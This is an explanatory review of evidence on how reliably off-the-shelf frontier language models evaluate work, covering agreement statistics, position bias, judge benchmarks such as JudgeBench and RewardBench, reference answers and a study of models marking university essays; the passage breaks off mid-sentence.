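# How reliably do off-the-shelf frontier models evaluate work? The evidence

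## How a model is used as an evaluator and how its reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. The best-known ones (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series) are general-purpose, so the same model writes code, translates and answers medical questions. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Since about 2023, people have also used such models to evaluate work, for instance to mark essays, grade mathematical proofs, review scientific papers or check what another AI system did. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge is a model asked to score, rank, pass or fail, or criticise a piece of work.

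The main attraction of using a model as an evaluator is cost, because expert marking is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures for translations and summaries mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that these measures do badly on work such as stories. A model can read open-ended work quickly and cheaply, but someone still has to test how reliable its judgments are, and the same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on how they test it.

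### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Gu and colleagues write the procedure as a formula, E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the work, C is everything else in the prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P is the model and E is the evaluation. C usually contains the question that the work answers, a rubric (a written list of criteria) and instructions for the form of the verdict, such as a whole number from 1 to 10. It may also contain a reference answer (a correct solution or a marking scheme). The model writes its reply one fragment at a time, choosing each partly at random, and then an ordinary program extracts the verdict. This last step sometimes fails. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, for ten yes-or-no verdicts on each of 210 short science answers, and 30 of the replies did not yield ten readable verdicts.

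In single scoring, the judge is given one piece of work and returns a mark, a grade or a set of yes-or-no answers. In pairwise judging, it compares two pieces and picks the better one, and some setups also allow a tie. In free criticism, the judge describes the faults it finds without using a scale, and a reader has to decide whether each fault is real.

Pairwise judging can detect small differences that a ten-point scale misses, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of works. Ten essays make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) add in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. However, a pairwise verdict does not show whether either essay is good enough to pass, which is often what a teacher needs to know.

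A reference answer can make a model a much more accurate judge. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, ten mathematics questions with answers from two weaker models, showing each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the candidate answers, then added its solution to the judging prompt, failures fell to 3. Evidently, GPT-4 could solve many of these problems, but the wrong answers in its prompt had misled it. Twenty trials on a 2023 model can't establish present error rates, but it is worth checking whether the judge in any study had a reference answer.

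### What counts as off-the-shelf

An off-the-shelf model is a general-purpose model as its developer supplies it. Whoever sets up the judge may steer it in any way that does not change the model's internal parameters, including long rubrics, graded examples in the prompt, tools such as web search or code execution, and multi-step pipelines. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes a very simple pipeline called the Arena-Hard judge, which writes its own reference answer before comparing two candidates. A panel of unmodified models that vote would also count.

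The definition excludes models given further training for the evaluation task, such as fine-tuned judges, which are trained on examples of judging, and reward models, which learn to output only a score. The distinction is a little blurred because developers also train general-purpose models on people's preferences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues attribute some of the models' agreement with human judges to that training.

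An off-the-shelf model may still be used with a tuned prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of reporting guidelines, describes the usual workflow, in which users choose the criteria, write a prompt, try various models and wordings, keep the best combination, score all the cases with it, and report how well the scores match some reference. A published figure therefore often describes the best-performing prompt. If the same pieces of work were used both to choose the prompt and to test it, the figure is probably too high.

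### Reliability and validity

Statisticians use "reliability" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, to mean that a judge gives the same verdict when asked again. Validity means that the verdict measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links poor reliability to random error, which scatters repeated verdicts, and poor validity to systematic error, which pushes verdicts the same way every time.

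Repeat consistency is easy to measure by running the same prompt several times and comparing the verdicts. It depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which model judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more consistent but doesn't guarantee that its verdicts are right.

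A model can give consistent verdicts and still have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Researchers detect this bias by showing each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was the most consistent of the models that Norman and colleagues tested for repeat consistency, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Yet its choices were 19 percentage points away from the even split between positions that an unbiased judge would show. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model when they ran the test in spring 2026, was off by 0.4 points. An overall split can also hide bias, because a lean towards the first position on some pairs cancels out a lean towards the second on others. MiniMax M2.7 was only 2 points away from an even split, but its verdict changed on 18% of pairs when the order was reversed. Some of those changes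 must be inconsistency rather than position bias, because the model also scored lower than most on repeat consistency.

Zhu argues that running one prompt many times measures only this sampling noise. A claim about the judge itself needs either correct labels or varied wordings of the instruction. Zhu built the 210 science answers from sentences that did or did not state each point on a checklist, so the correct labels were known. Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were absent and missed only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all its errors were lenient, and averaging over repeated runs would probably do little to remove such a consistent bias.

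Zhu's experiment also shows that KR-20, one of the statistics evaluators have begun to borrow from educational testing, can mislead when used to measure a judge's reliability. KR-20 measures how consistently the items of a test rank the candidates. It was 0.522 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free labels. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality. The 0.52 for Haiku therefore mostly reflects the spread in the answers' quality rather than Haiku's reliability.

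A judge can give stable verdicts because it fails to detect changes in quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a valid judge as one whose verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and changes when an edit alters that quality. The researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach (an edit might extend a result from one river basin to all basins). With the judges set to comparable levels of stability, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach.

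### What a verdict can be compared with

Testing validity requires a standard independent of the judge. Studies use provably correct answers, expert verdicts, or errors that the researchers planted.

Provably correct answers are the most reliable standard for checking a model's judgments. A mathematics problem may have a known solution, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so the standard doesn't depend on a marker's judgment. But most work that people want marked, such as essays, has no provably correct grade. A model that can solve the problem itself may also only need to compare its answer with the one it is marking, in which case the test measures problem-solving at least as much as evaluation.

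Expert verdicts can be used to check a model's evaluations of essays, medical advice and research papers, but the expert may be wrong or may have had a different question in mind. Chehbouni and colleagues point to SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries. Its annotators looked at five summaries side by side and rated them from 1 to 5. Later studies compared model judges with those ratings but used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, showed the summaries singly or in pairs, and in some cases defined "fluency" differently from the annotators' instructions or not at all. These differences make agreement hard to interpret. Human votes may also depend on surface form. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known collection. A model judge could agree with people fairly often on the same basis.

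In a planted-error test, researchers insert a mistake into work believed to be sound and check whether the judge finds it. They know exactly what the inserted mistake is and where it is. However, planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and false alarms are hard to count because the original may contain real errors of its own.

A good match with any of these standards addresses only part of validity. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that a valid evaluation must also consider what happens when people act on the scores.

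### Measures of agreement and of error-finding

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which judge and human agree. It can mislead when most of the work falls into one category. Suppose that a judge and a human marker each pass or fail the same 100 essays:

| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Judge fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 essays. But each of them passes 90, and two markers who never read the essays and passed 90% of them at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

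κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the example κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Had the markers agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails instead, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.80. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are a convention with no particular evidence behind them.

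When one category is very common, κ can be close to zero even when raters usually agree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three raters classify 57 medical trials on several features, including whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. On that feature the raters agreed 84% of the time, but κ was 0.04 because nearly all the trials randomised individuals. The paper treats this as a defect of κ and recommends a different coefficient, AC1, which was 0.88 for the same ratings. But the low κ is arguably informative, because the raters had hardly shown that they could identify the same community trials: one found six, another found four and the third found none. Somebody who wants a judge to catch the few failing essays needs evidence of that ability to identify rare cases. In the table above, 15 essays received a fail from at least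 one marker, and the markers agreed on 5 of those.

When work is marked on a scale, 6 against 7 is a smaller disagreement than 2 against 7. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a form of κ that accounts for this by penalizing disagreements in proportion to the square of the gap, so a difference of two marks is penalized four times as much as a difference of one. Because small differences are penalized lightly, QWK can be high even if the judge seldom gives exactly the human's mark. Correlation, another common measure, is even less strict, because a judge that gives every essay two marks too many still correlates perfectly with the human marker.

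Free-form criticism needs different measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of the real errors that the judge flags. If a paper contains ten errors and the judge reports eight, of which six are real, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A judge can easily raise its recall by flagging everything, but this lowers its precision, so either number alone is of little use. Researchers can measure recall directly by planting errors and counting how many the judge flags, but to measure precision, someone has to check every flag.

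### The human ceiling and the 2023 MT-Bench study

Qualified people also disagree with one another, and the rate at which they agree on the same work is called the human ceiling. A judge with a κ of 0.6 looks weak if experts reach 0.8 with each other, but strong if they reach 0.55. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators reached an average κ of 0.801 with one another on 1,994 items, and 27 of the 54 models measured against that benchmark made the top tier. The nine human raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so human disagreement would explain little of any large gap between a judge's ratings and theirs.

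The comparison with human agreement also made model judges popular. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. On the first part, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

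A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. Suppose that each person departs from the majority view on one pair in ten, independently of the others. Two people then agree 82% of the time, but a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also interpret their result as closeness to the majority. Agreement rose from about 70% for pairs of models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal pairs. When the researchers showed voters a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, the voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

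The same paper documented position bias, where a model's verdict depends on the order in which it sees the answers. In a deliberately hard test with two very similar answers from one model, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 24%. Adding graded examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though the paper warns that this may not make its verdicts more accurate.

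The 85% and 81% exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. If both are included, with the changed verdicts counted as ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The exclusion of ties also explains most of a discrepancy in later work. Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement on MT-Bench with a κ of about 0.48 and attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they take to be about a third. But with chance agreement at a third, 85% would give a κ of about 0.77. A κ of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of roughly 65%, close to the 2023 figure with ties included, so the κ was apparently calculated with ties and the 85% without them.

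## Tests in which the correct verdict is known

Researchers can test a judge without relying on anyone's opinion by giving it answers that a program or a worked solution has already shown to be right or wrong. In most such tests, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Researchers establish the "correct" verdicts in quite different ways, so the same score can mean different things from test to test.

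### How researchers build the pairs

MT-Bench, the 2023 collection described above, uses people's votes rather than verdicts known to be correct. One of its questions is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. The voters often disagreed with one another, so even an ideal judge would match well under 100% of their votes.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". It was designed for reward models, but a prompted model can take it too. Nearly half the labels have a firm basis, because 984 pairs set a correct program against one with a bug and 447 set a sound solution to a mathematics problem against a faulty one. The other labels depend more on the builders' choices. They treat a refusal as the correct answer to a dangerous request and a helpful reply as the correct answer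 to a harmless request that contains an alarming word. Some of the chat pairs set a strong model's answer against a much weaker model's.

*JudgeBench* uses only questions with known answers, taken from university-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. Its builders had GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, answer each question several times, and a program marked the results. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right sometimes but not always, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. They had a smaller model check the marking, because the program sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its formatting. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

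Because one model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, so a judge can't just pick the more polished one or favour its own writing. But the pairs are especially hard for the model that wrote them. On a second set of pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. GPT-4o wrote the standard JudgeBench pairs, so comparing it with later models on them is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o.

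The scoring rule in the original paper is also strict. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed 50.9% of the pairs. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o had some ability to tell the answers apart, although the paper describes its result as no better than random guessing.

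### RewardBench 2

When *JudgeBench* appeared, the best reward models scored up to 97% on the mathematics and code in RewardBench. *JudgeBench* suggested that some of the test material may have been in the models' training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people had typed into chatbots. In most of the test, the judge must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

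The best general-purpose model in their results was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. The researchers tried two ways of prompting each model and reported the better result, so these averages are slightly high. Scores also varied widely between subjects. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5% on safety but 41.9% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A short program can check such instructions perfectly, so it is the better choice for enforcing a word limit or a banned letter.

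These 2025 models have since been replaced by their developers, but the test remains in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 1,763 of its cases, leaving out a part in which several answers are equally correct. It sets aside 500 for developing its method and tests prompted judges on the remaining 1,263. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 188 tested models and does not class the benchmark as saturated, which would mean that scores had bunched near the maximum.

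### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 21 general-purpose models from nine developers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the original RewardBench. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026, all at temperature 0 and with a single prompt template. On RewardBench they shuffled the order of the answers, because the standard program always puts the preferred answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. The table gives raw agreement with the labels for nine of the models, with κ (agreement corrected for chance) in brackets.

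| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.511) | 96.4% (0.841) | 95.6% (0.898) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.489) | 95.6% (0.875) | 94.3% (0.879) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% (0.441) | 85.4% (0.687) | 94.4% (0.880) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% (0.435) | 83.1% (0.653) | 93.7% (0.873) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (0.457) | 81.2% (0.606) | 94.0% (0.879) |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% (0.451) | 75.1% (0.487) | 90.6% (0.809) |
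| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.451) | 66.7% (0.309) | 88.3% (0.745) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.465) | 66.4% (0.283) | 89.2% (0.769) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% (0.392) | 65.6% (0.271) | 85.2% (0.679) |

Models' scores on JudgeBench improved greatly in under two years. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, picked the right answer in two thirds of the pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026, did so in about 96%. Those two differ by only three pairs out of 350, which doesn't establish which is better. Among OpenAI's models, κ rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o's handicap on pairs that it wrote itself may explain part of the first increase, but not the second.

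MT-Bench shows almost none of this progress. The same three OpenAI models have κ values of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on it. The highest raw agreement of any model, 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is almost the same as GPT-4's in 2023. This is probably because the judges have reached the limit set by disagreement among the voters. MT-Bench can still expose a very weak judge, but it is little help in choosing between two good ones.

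GPT-4o's 66.7% is not directly comparable with the 56.6% it scored in the original JudgeBench paper with its best prompt, because Norman and colleagues took one verdict per pair, whereas the original rule requires the right verdict in both orders. A rough conversion is possible. When a judge reverses its verdict after the order is swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the share of pairs it gets right in both orders is its average accuracy minus half its reversal rate. For GPT-4o-mini, which scored 67.6% and reversed itself on 38.0% of pairs, that gives 48.6%, close to the 50.0% in the original paper. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.4 would score about 76% under the original rule and Claude Opus 4.6 well over 90%.

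Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of several models, the working that a model writes out before it answers. They wanted to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 ran without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a budget of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The Claude models reason this way only on request. The effect could be large. On *JudgeBench*, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. GPT-5.4's 81.2% is therefore probably well below what it can do in normal use. GPT-oss 120B, an open OpenAI model whose reasoning the researchers did not restrict, beat it by four points at 6% of the price per input token.

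The judges' ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranks 5th by κ on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. DeepSeek V3.2 drops from 3rd to 13th. Eleven of the 21 models move by at least four places between some pair of benchmarks. Norman and colleagues write that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are in the top three on every benchmark, but in their table Opus is fourth on RewardBench, slightly behind third place.

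Some of these changes in rank are noise. All 21 judges lie within 13.5 points of κ on MT-Bench, and neighbours are less than one point apart on average, so a tiny change in score can move a model several places. But Llama's fall on JudgeBench, where the scores span 60.4 points, is real. Llama matches people's preferences about as well as the best models do, yet it often fails to identify which of two similar answers is correct. Somebody who chose a judge for mathematics or code by its MT-Bench score could easily choose a bad one.

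### The gap between raw agreement and κ

Norman and colleagues strongly emphasize what they call kappa deflation, the amount by which raw agreement exceeds κ. On MT-Bench it is between 33.8 and 41.3 points for every judge. As noted in the previous section, chance agreement cannot explain all of this gap, and they apparently included the human ties when calculating κ but left them out of the raw figure.

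The paper's appendix supports that reading, since it lists MT-Bench's labels as A, B or tie, and the definition of κ does not exclude ties. We can estimate how much the ties matter from the 2023 figures of Zheng and colleagues. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs and chance agreement was 50%, which gives a κ of 0.70. With ties, agreement was 66% and chance agreement was 33%, which gives a κ of 0.49. Of the 36 points between 85% and 0.49, about 15 come from the correction for chance and 21 from including ties.

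On the other two benchmarks, no pair is labeled a tie. If each position holds the right answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and the formula for κ reduces to 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the raw agreement. Kappa deflation, the gap between raw agreement and κ, is then 1 − pₒ, which is the judge's error rate. For example, GPT-4o disagreed with 11.7% of RewardBench's labels, and its gap there is 13.8 points. Kappa deflation on these tests therefore provides almost no information beyond the raw score, and it is small for the best judges because they make few mistakes.

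Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on JudgeBench doesn't fit this formula. Its raw agreement of 96.4% should give a κ of about 0.93, but Norman and colleagues report 0.841. Perhaps the model sometimes declared a tie or gave no readable verdict, and the raw figure excluded those replies while κ included them as misses. If that happened on about 5% of pairs, it would account for the difference, and Gemini's share of correct verdicts on all 350 pairs would be nearer 92%. It would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher κ than Gemini despite its lower raw score.

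### Position, repetition and length

The lean towards one position on MT-Bench ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the 19 points reported above for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models generally leaned less, but there were clear exceptions. GPT-5.4 leaned by 8.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4, both more than GPT-4o's 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaned by 12.5 points, even though it was among the most consistent models when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

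Most judges were less stable on harder material. Across the 17 models with results for repeated runs, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. It rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and tripled for GPT-4o-mini, but fell to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably because a judge that can identify the right answer will pick it in either order, whereas even a good judge may have no clear preference between two blog posts of similar merit. Average agreement between repeated runs also fell slightly, from 0.944 to 0.913, where 1 is perfect. Setting the temperature to 0 evidently doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable.

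To test for length bias, the researchers correlated each verdict with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was at most 0.010 for every model, and they conclude that the preference for long answers found in 2023 has largely faded. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation. The researchers also limit the finding to the one prompt template they used.

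### Solving a problem and judging an answer to it

*JudgeBench* tested whether checking an answer is easier than producing one by having four models solve the benchmark's questions as well as judge pairs of answers to them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as accurate at one as at the other. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. All four models judged better than they solved in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9% for GPT-4o) and solved better than they judged in coding (73.8% against 59.5%). A faulty step in a calculation may be easier to spot than a bug that shows up only when the program runs.

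A judge that solved 55% of the questions, picked the matching answer on those and guessed on the rest would be right on about 77% of pairs when each is shown in a single order. GPT-4o scored only 66.7% when Norman and colleagues tested it. Either the wrong answers misled it on problems it could solve, as happened to GPT-4 in 2023, or it found the wrong answers convincing on problems it couldn't. The second explanation is quite likely on JudgeBench, because the wrong answers there are GPT-4o's own mistakes.

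Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined the link question by question in *No Free Labels*. For the study, financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with full reference solutions. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under a given accounting standard. Each question took about an hour to write and check. Six models answered these questions and 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts gave three verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. Since the experts had marked the judges' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

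The judges had either no reference answer, their own answer as a reference, or a human expert's answer as a reference. The table shows the agreement (κ) between GPT-4o and the experts.

| What GPT-4o judged | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, on questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairs, on questions it had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
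| Single answers, on questions it had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single answers, on questions it had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer in the prompt, GPT-4o was poor at judging responses to questions that it couldn't answer itself. Adding one raised its agreement on pairs from 0.30 to 0.83, nearly the level for the other questions, so the main obstacle was that GPT-4o didn't know the correct answer rather than that these questions were harder to mark. All five judges improved when given an expert's answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, could judge better with one than GPT-4o did without one.

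This qualifies the 2023 finding that GPT-4 marks mathematics better when it first writes its own solution. The method helps when that solution is right, but GPT-4o did worse at comparing pairs of answers with a wrong reference answer than with none. Mistakes can also spread when other people reuse a model's solutions. Researchers had been grading models against reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for 40 MT-Bench questions. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed those answers and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

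A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together reached a κ of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers after experts had confirmed them. They reached 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. Having an expert check a model's solution is therefore a reasonable substitute for having the expert write one, and is usually cheaper.

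A judge that is given the correct answer mostly has to compare two texts, which much weaker models can do. *Judge's Verdict* gave every judge the correct answer, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest κ of all 54 models, at 0.813. The same model came last of 21 on JudgeBench, where Norman and colleagues supplied no reference answer. The questions and the human markers also differed, but the reversal suggests that a good result with a reference answer is no evidence of how well a model will judge without one.

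The judges in BFF-Bench are old models, and a 2026 model would presumably answer more of the questions correctly and so judge responses to more of them well. The scores of about 96% on JudgeBench probably have much the same cause, since frontier models can now solve most exam and contest problems of that kind. Some may also have been trained on the questions, because the source material has been public since 2024. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect similar accuracy on problems that the models still can't solve.

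### Work without a provable answer

Tests with known answers also make the judge's task easier than ordinary marking. Exactly one answer in a JudgeBench pair is right, so a judge that finds an error in one can pick the other without reading it, which a teacher marking a single script cannot do. In BFF-Bench, even on questions that GPT-4o could answer, its κ without a reference was 0.78 for pairs and 0.46 for single answers. Krumdick and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because they built the pairs to contain one right and one wrong answer.

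The known answer is usually a final result, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or a program that passes its tests. An answer that reaches the right number by a bad argument counts as right, so a judge can score well without following the argument. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can grade a proof, which consists entirely of its argument, or decide how much credit a half-finished solution deserves.

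On more open questions, the labels are less certain. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models check each answer and kept it only when both gave the same verdict. The researchers looked over a sample, but for most of these 475 prompts the "correct" verdict is just the one the two models agreed on. A new judge would therefore score well if it shared the two models' blind spots, and would lose marks for catching an error they had both missed.

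Test builders also tend to remove the difficult cases. The professionals who wrote BFF-Bench aimed for questions with unambiguous answers, and they had the solutions beside them when they marked. Even so, all three markers agreed whether an answer was right or wrong only 54% of the time. Krumdick and colleagues settled most of the rest by majority and dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Dropping those answers is sensible in a test that needs a definite key, but disputed cases are common when people mark essays or review papers, and a test without them can't measure how well a model handles them.

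## Comparison with university markers

Researchers test models on university essays by comparing the models' marks with academics' marks. Academics often disagree about the same essay, so the results are harder to interpret than they look.

### The OpRaise study

OpRaise published *AI in University Assessment* in May 2026. Deborah Talmi of Cambridge leads the project, which includes psychologists and AI researchers at several British universities. The team collected 761 psychology essays and other long assignments from 125 student volunteers at three universities, along with the official marks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, marked all of them. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the essays and kept each model's most accurate prompt. They then averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

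British universities mark out of 100 and group the marks into bands. A First is 70 or more, an upper second 60 to 69, a lower second 50 to 59 and a Third 40 to 49, and anything lower is a fail. The table shows how the combined marks compared with the human ones. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) later gave a fuller account of the same data, including the share of essays with a human mark in the 60s.

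| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Models and humans gave the same band | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Human mark was in the 60s | 53% | about 50% | 36% |
| Average difference in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The agreement on bands is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who gave every Cambridge essay 65 without reading it would have matched the human band 53% of the time, compared with 63% for the models. At Manchester Metropolitan, the same approach would have matched 36%, slightly more than the models did. However, such a marker would have a QWK of zero, so the models could evidently tell better essays from worse ones to some extent.

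OpRaise's figures include the essays the team used to choose the prompts. When Corsi and colleagues left those essays out, they got nearly the same results, with QWK of 0.61, 0.42 and 0.34. They also found that the combined marks were not reliably better than the best single model's, because the three models tend to make the same errors.

Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. Telling Claude and Gemini how many essays usually fall in each band cut their average error by about half a mark.

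All three models were very consistent when they marked the same essays on different days, with intraclass correlations (ICC, where 1 means identical marks) between 0.97 and 1.00. They also agreed closely with one another, with an ICC of 0.91, yet all three chose the same band for only 56% of essays, probably for two reasons. The 0.91 is the reliability of the three models' average, and Corsi and colleagues give 0.78 for a single model. The models' marks also averaged about 61, close to the boundary between an upper and a lower second, where a difference of a few marks can change the band.

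OpRaise reported that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary and had more complex sentences, and that human marks were hardly related to any of these features. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, describes this as rewarding "style over substance". The October analysis by Corsi and colleagues weakens that claim, because it found that length and vocabulary also predicted the human marks, by similar amounts. One step up on their combined measure of length and information was associated with 0.98 more marks from humans and 0.84 more from the models. Only sentence complexity was related to the models' marks (0.34 per step) but not to the human ones (0.01).

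The language measures and the university together still explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined marks, but only 11.1% in the human marks. Since the effects are of similar size, much of this difference must arise because human marks vary more for other reasons. Human markers could be making good judgments about an essay's argument, which the measures can't detect, or they could be marking inconsistently.

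### Marking the best work down and the weakest up

On average, the combined marks were 11.9 too low on essays that humans had given a First, 11.6 too high on those below 50, and off by less than 2 on those in the low 60s. The University of Cambridge warns in its announcement that AI marking "underestimates brilliance", but part of this pattern would appear even if the second marker were human.

A human mark depends partly on the essay's quality and partly on chance, such as which academic read it. The essays with the highest marks therefore tend to be both good and lucky. A second marker will tend to give these essays lower marks, and the lowest-marked essays higher ones, because the second mark doesn't depend on the same chance factors. If the two markers' marks have the same average and spread and correlate at r, then when the first marker puts an essay d marks above the average, the second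 will on average put it r × d marks above.

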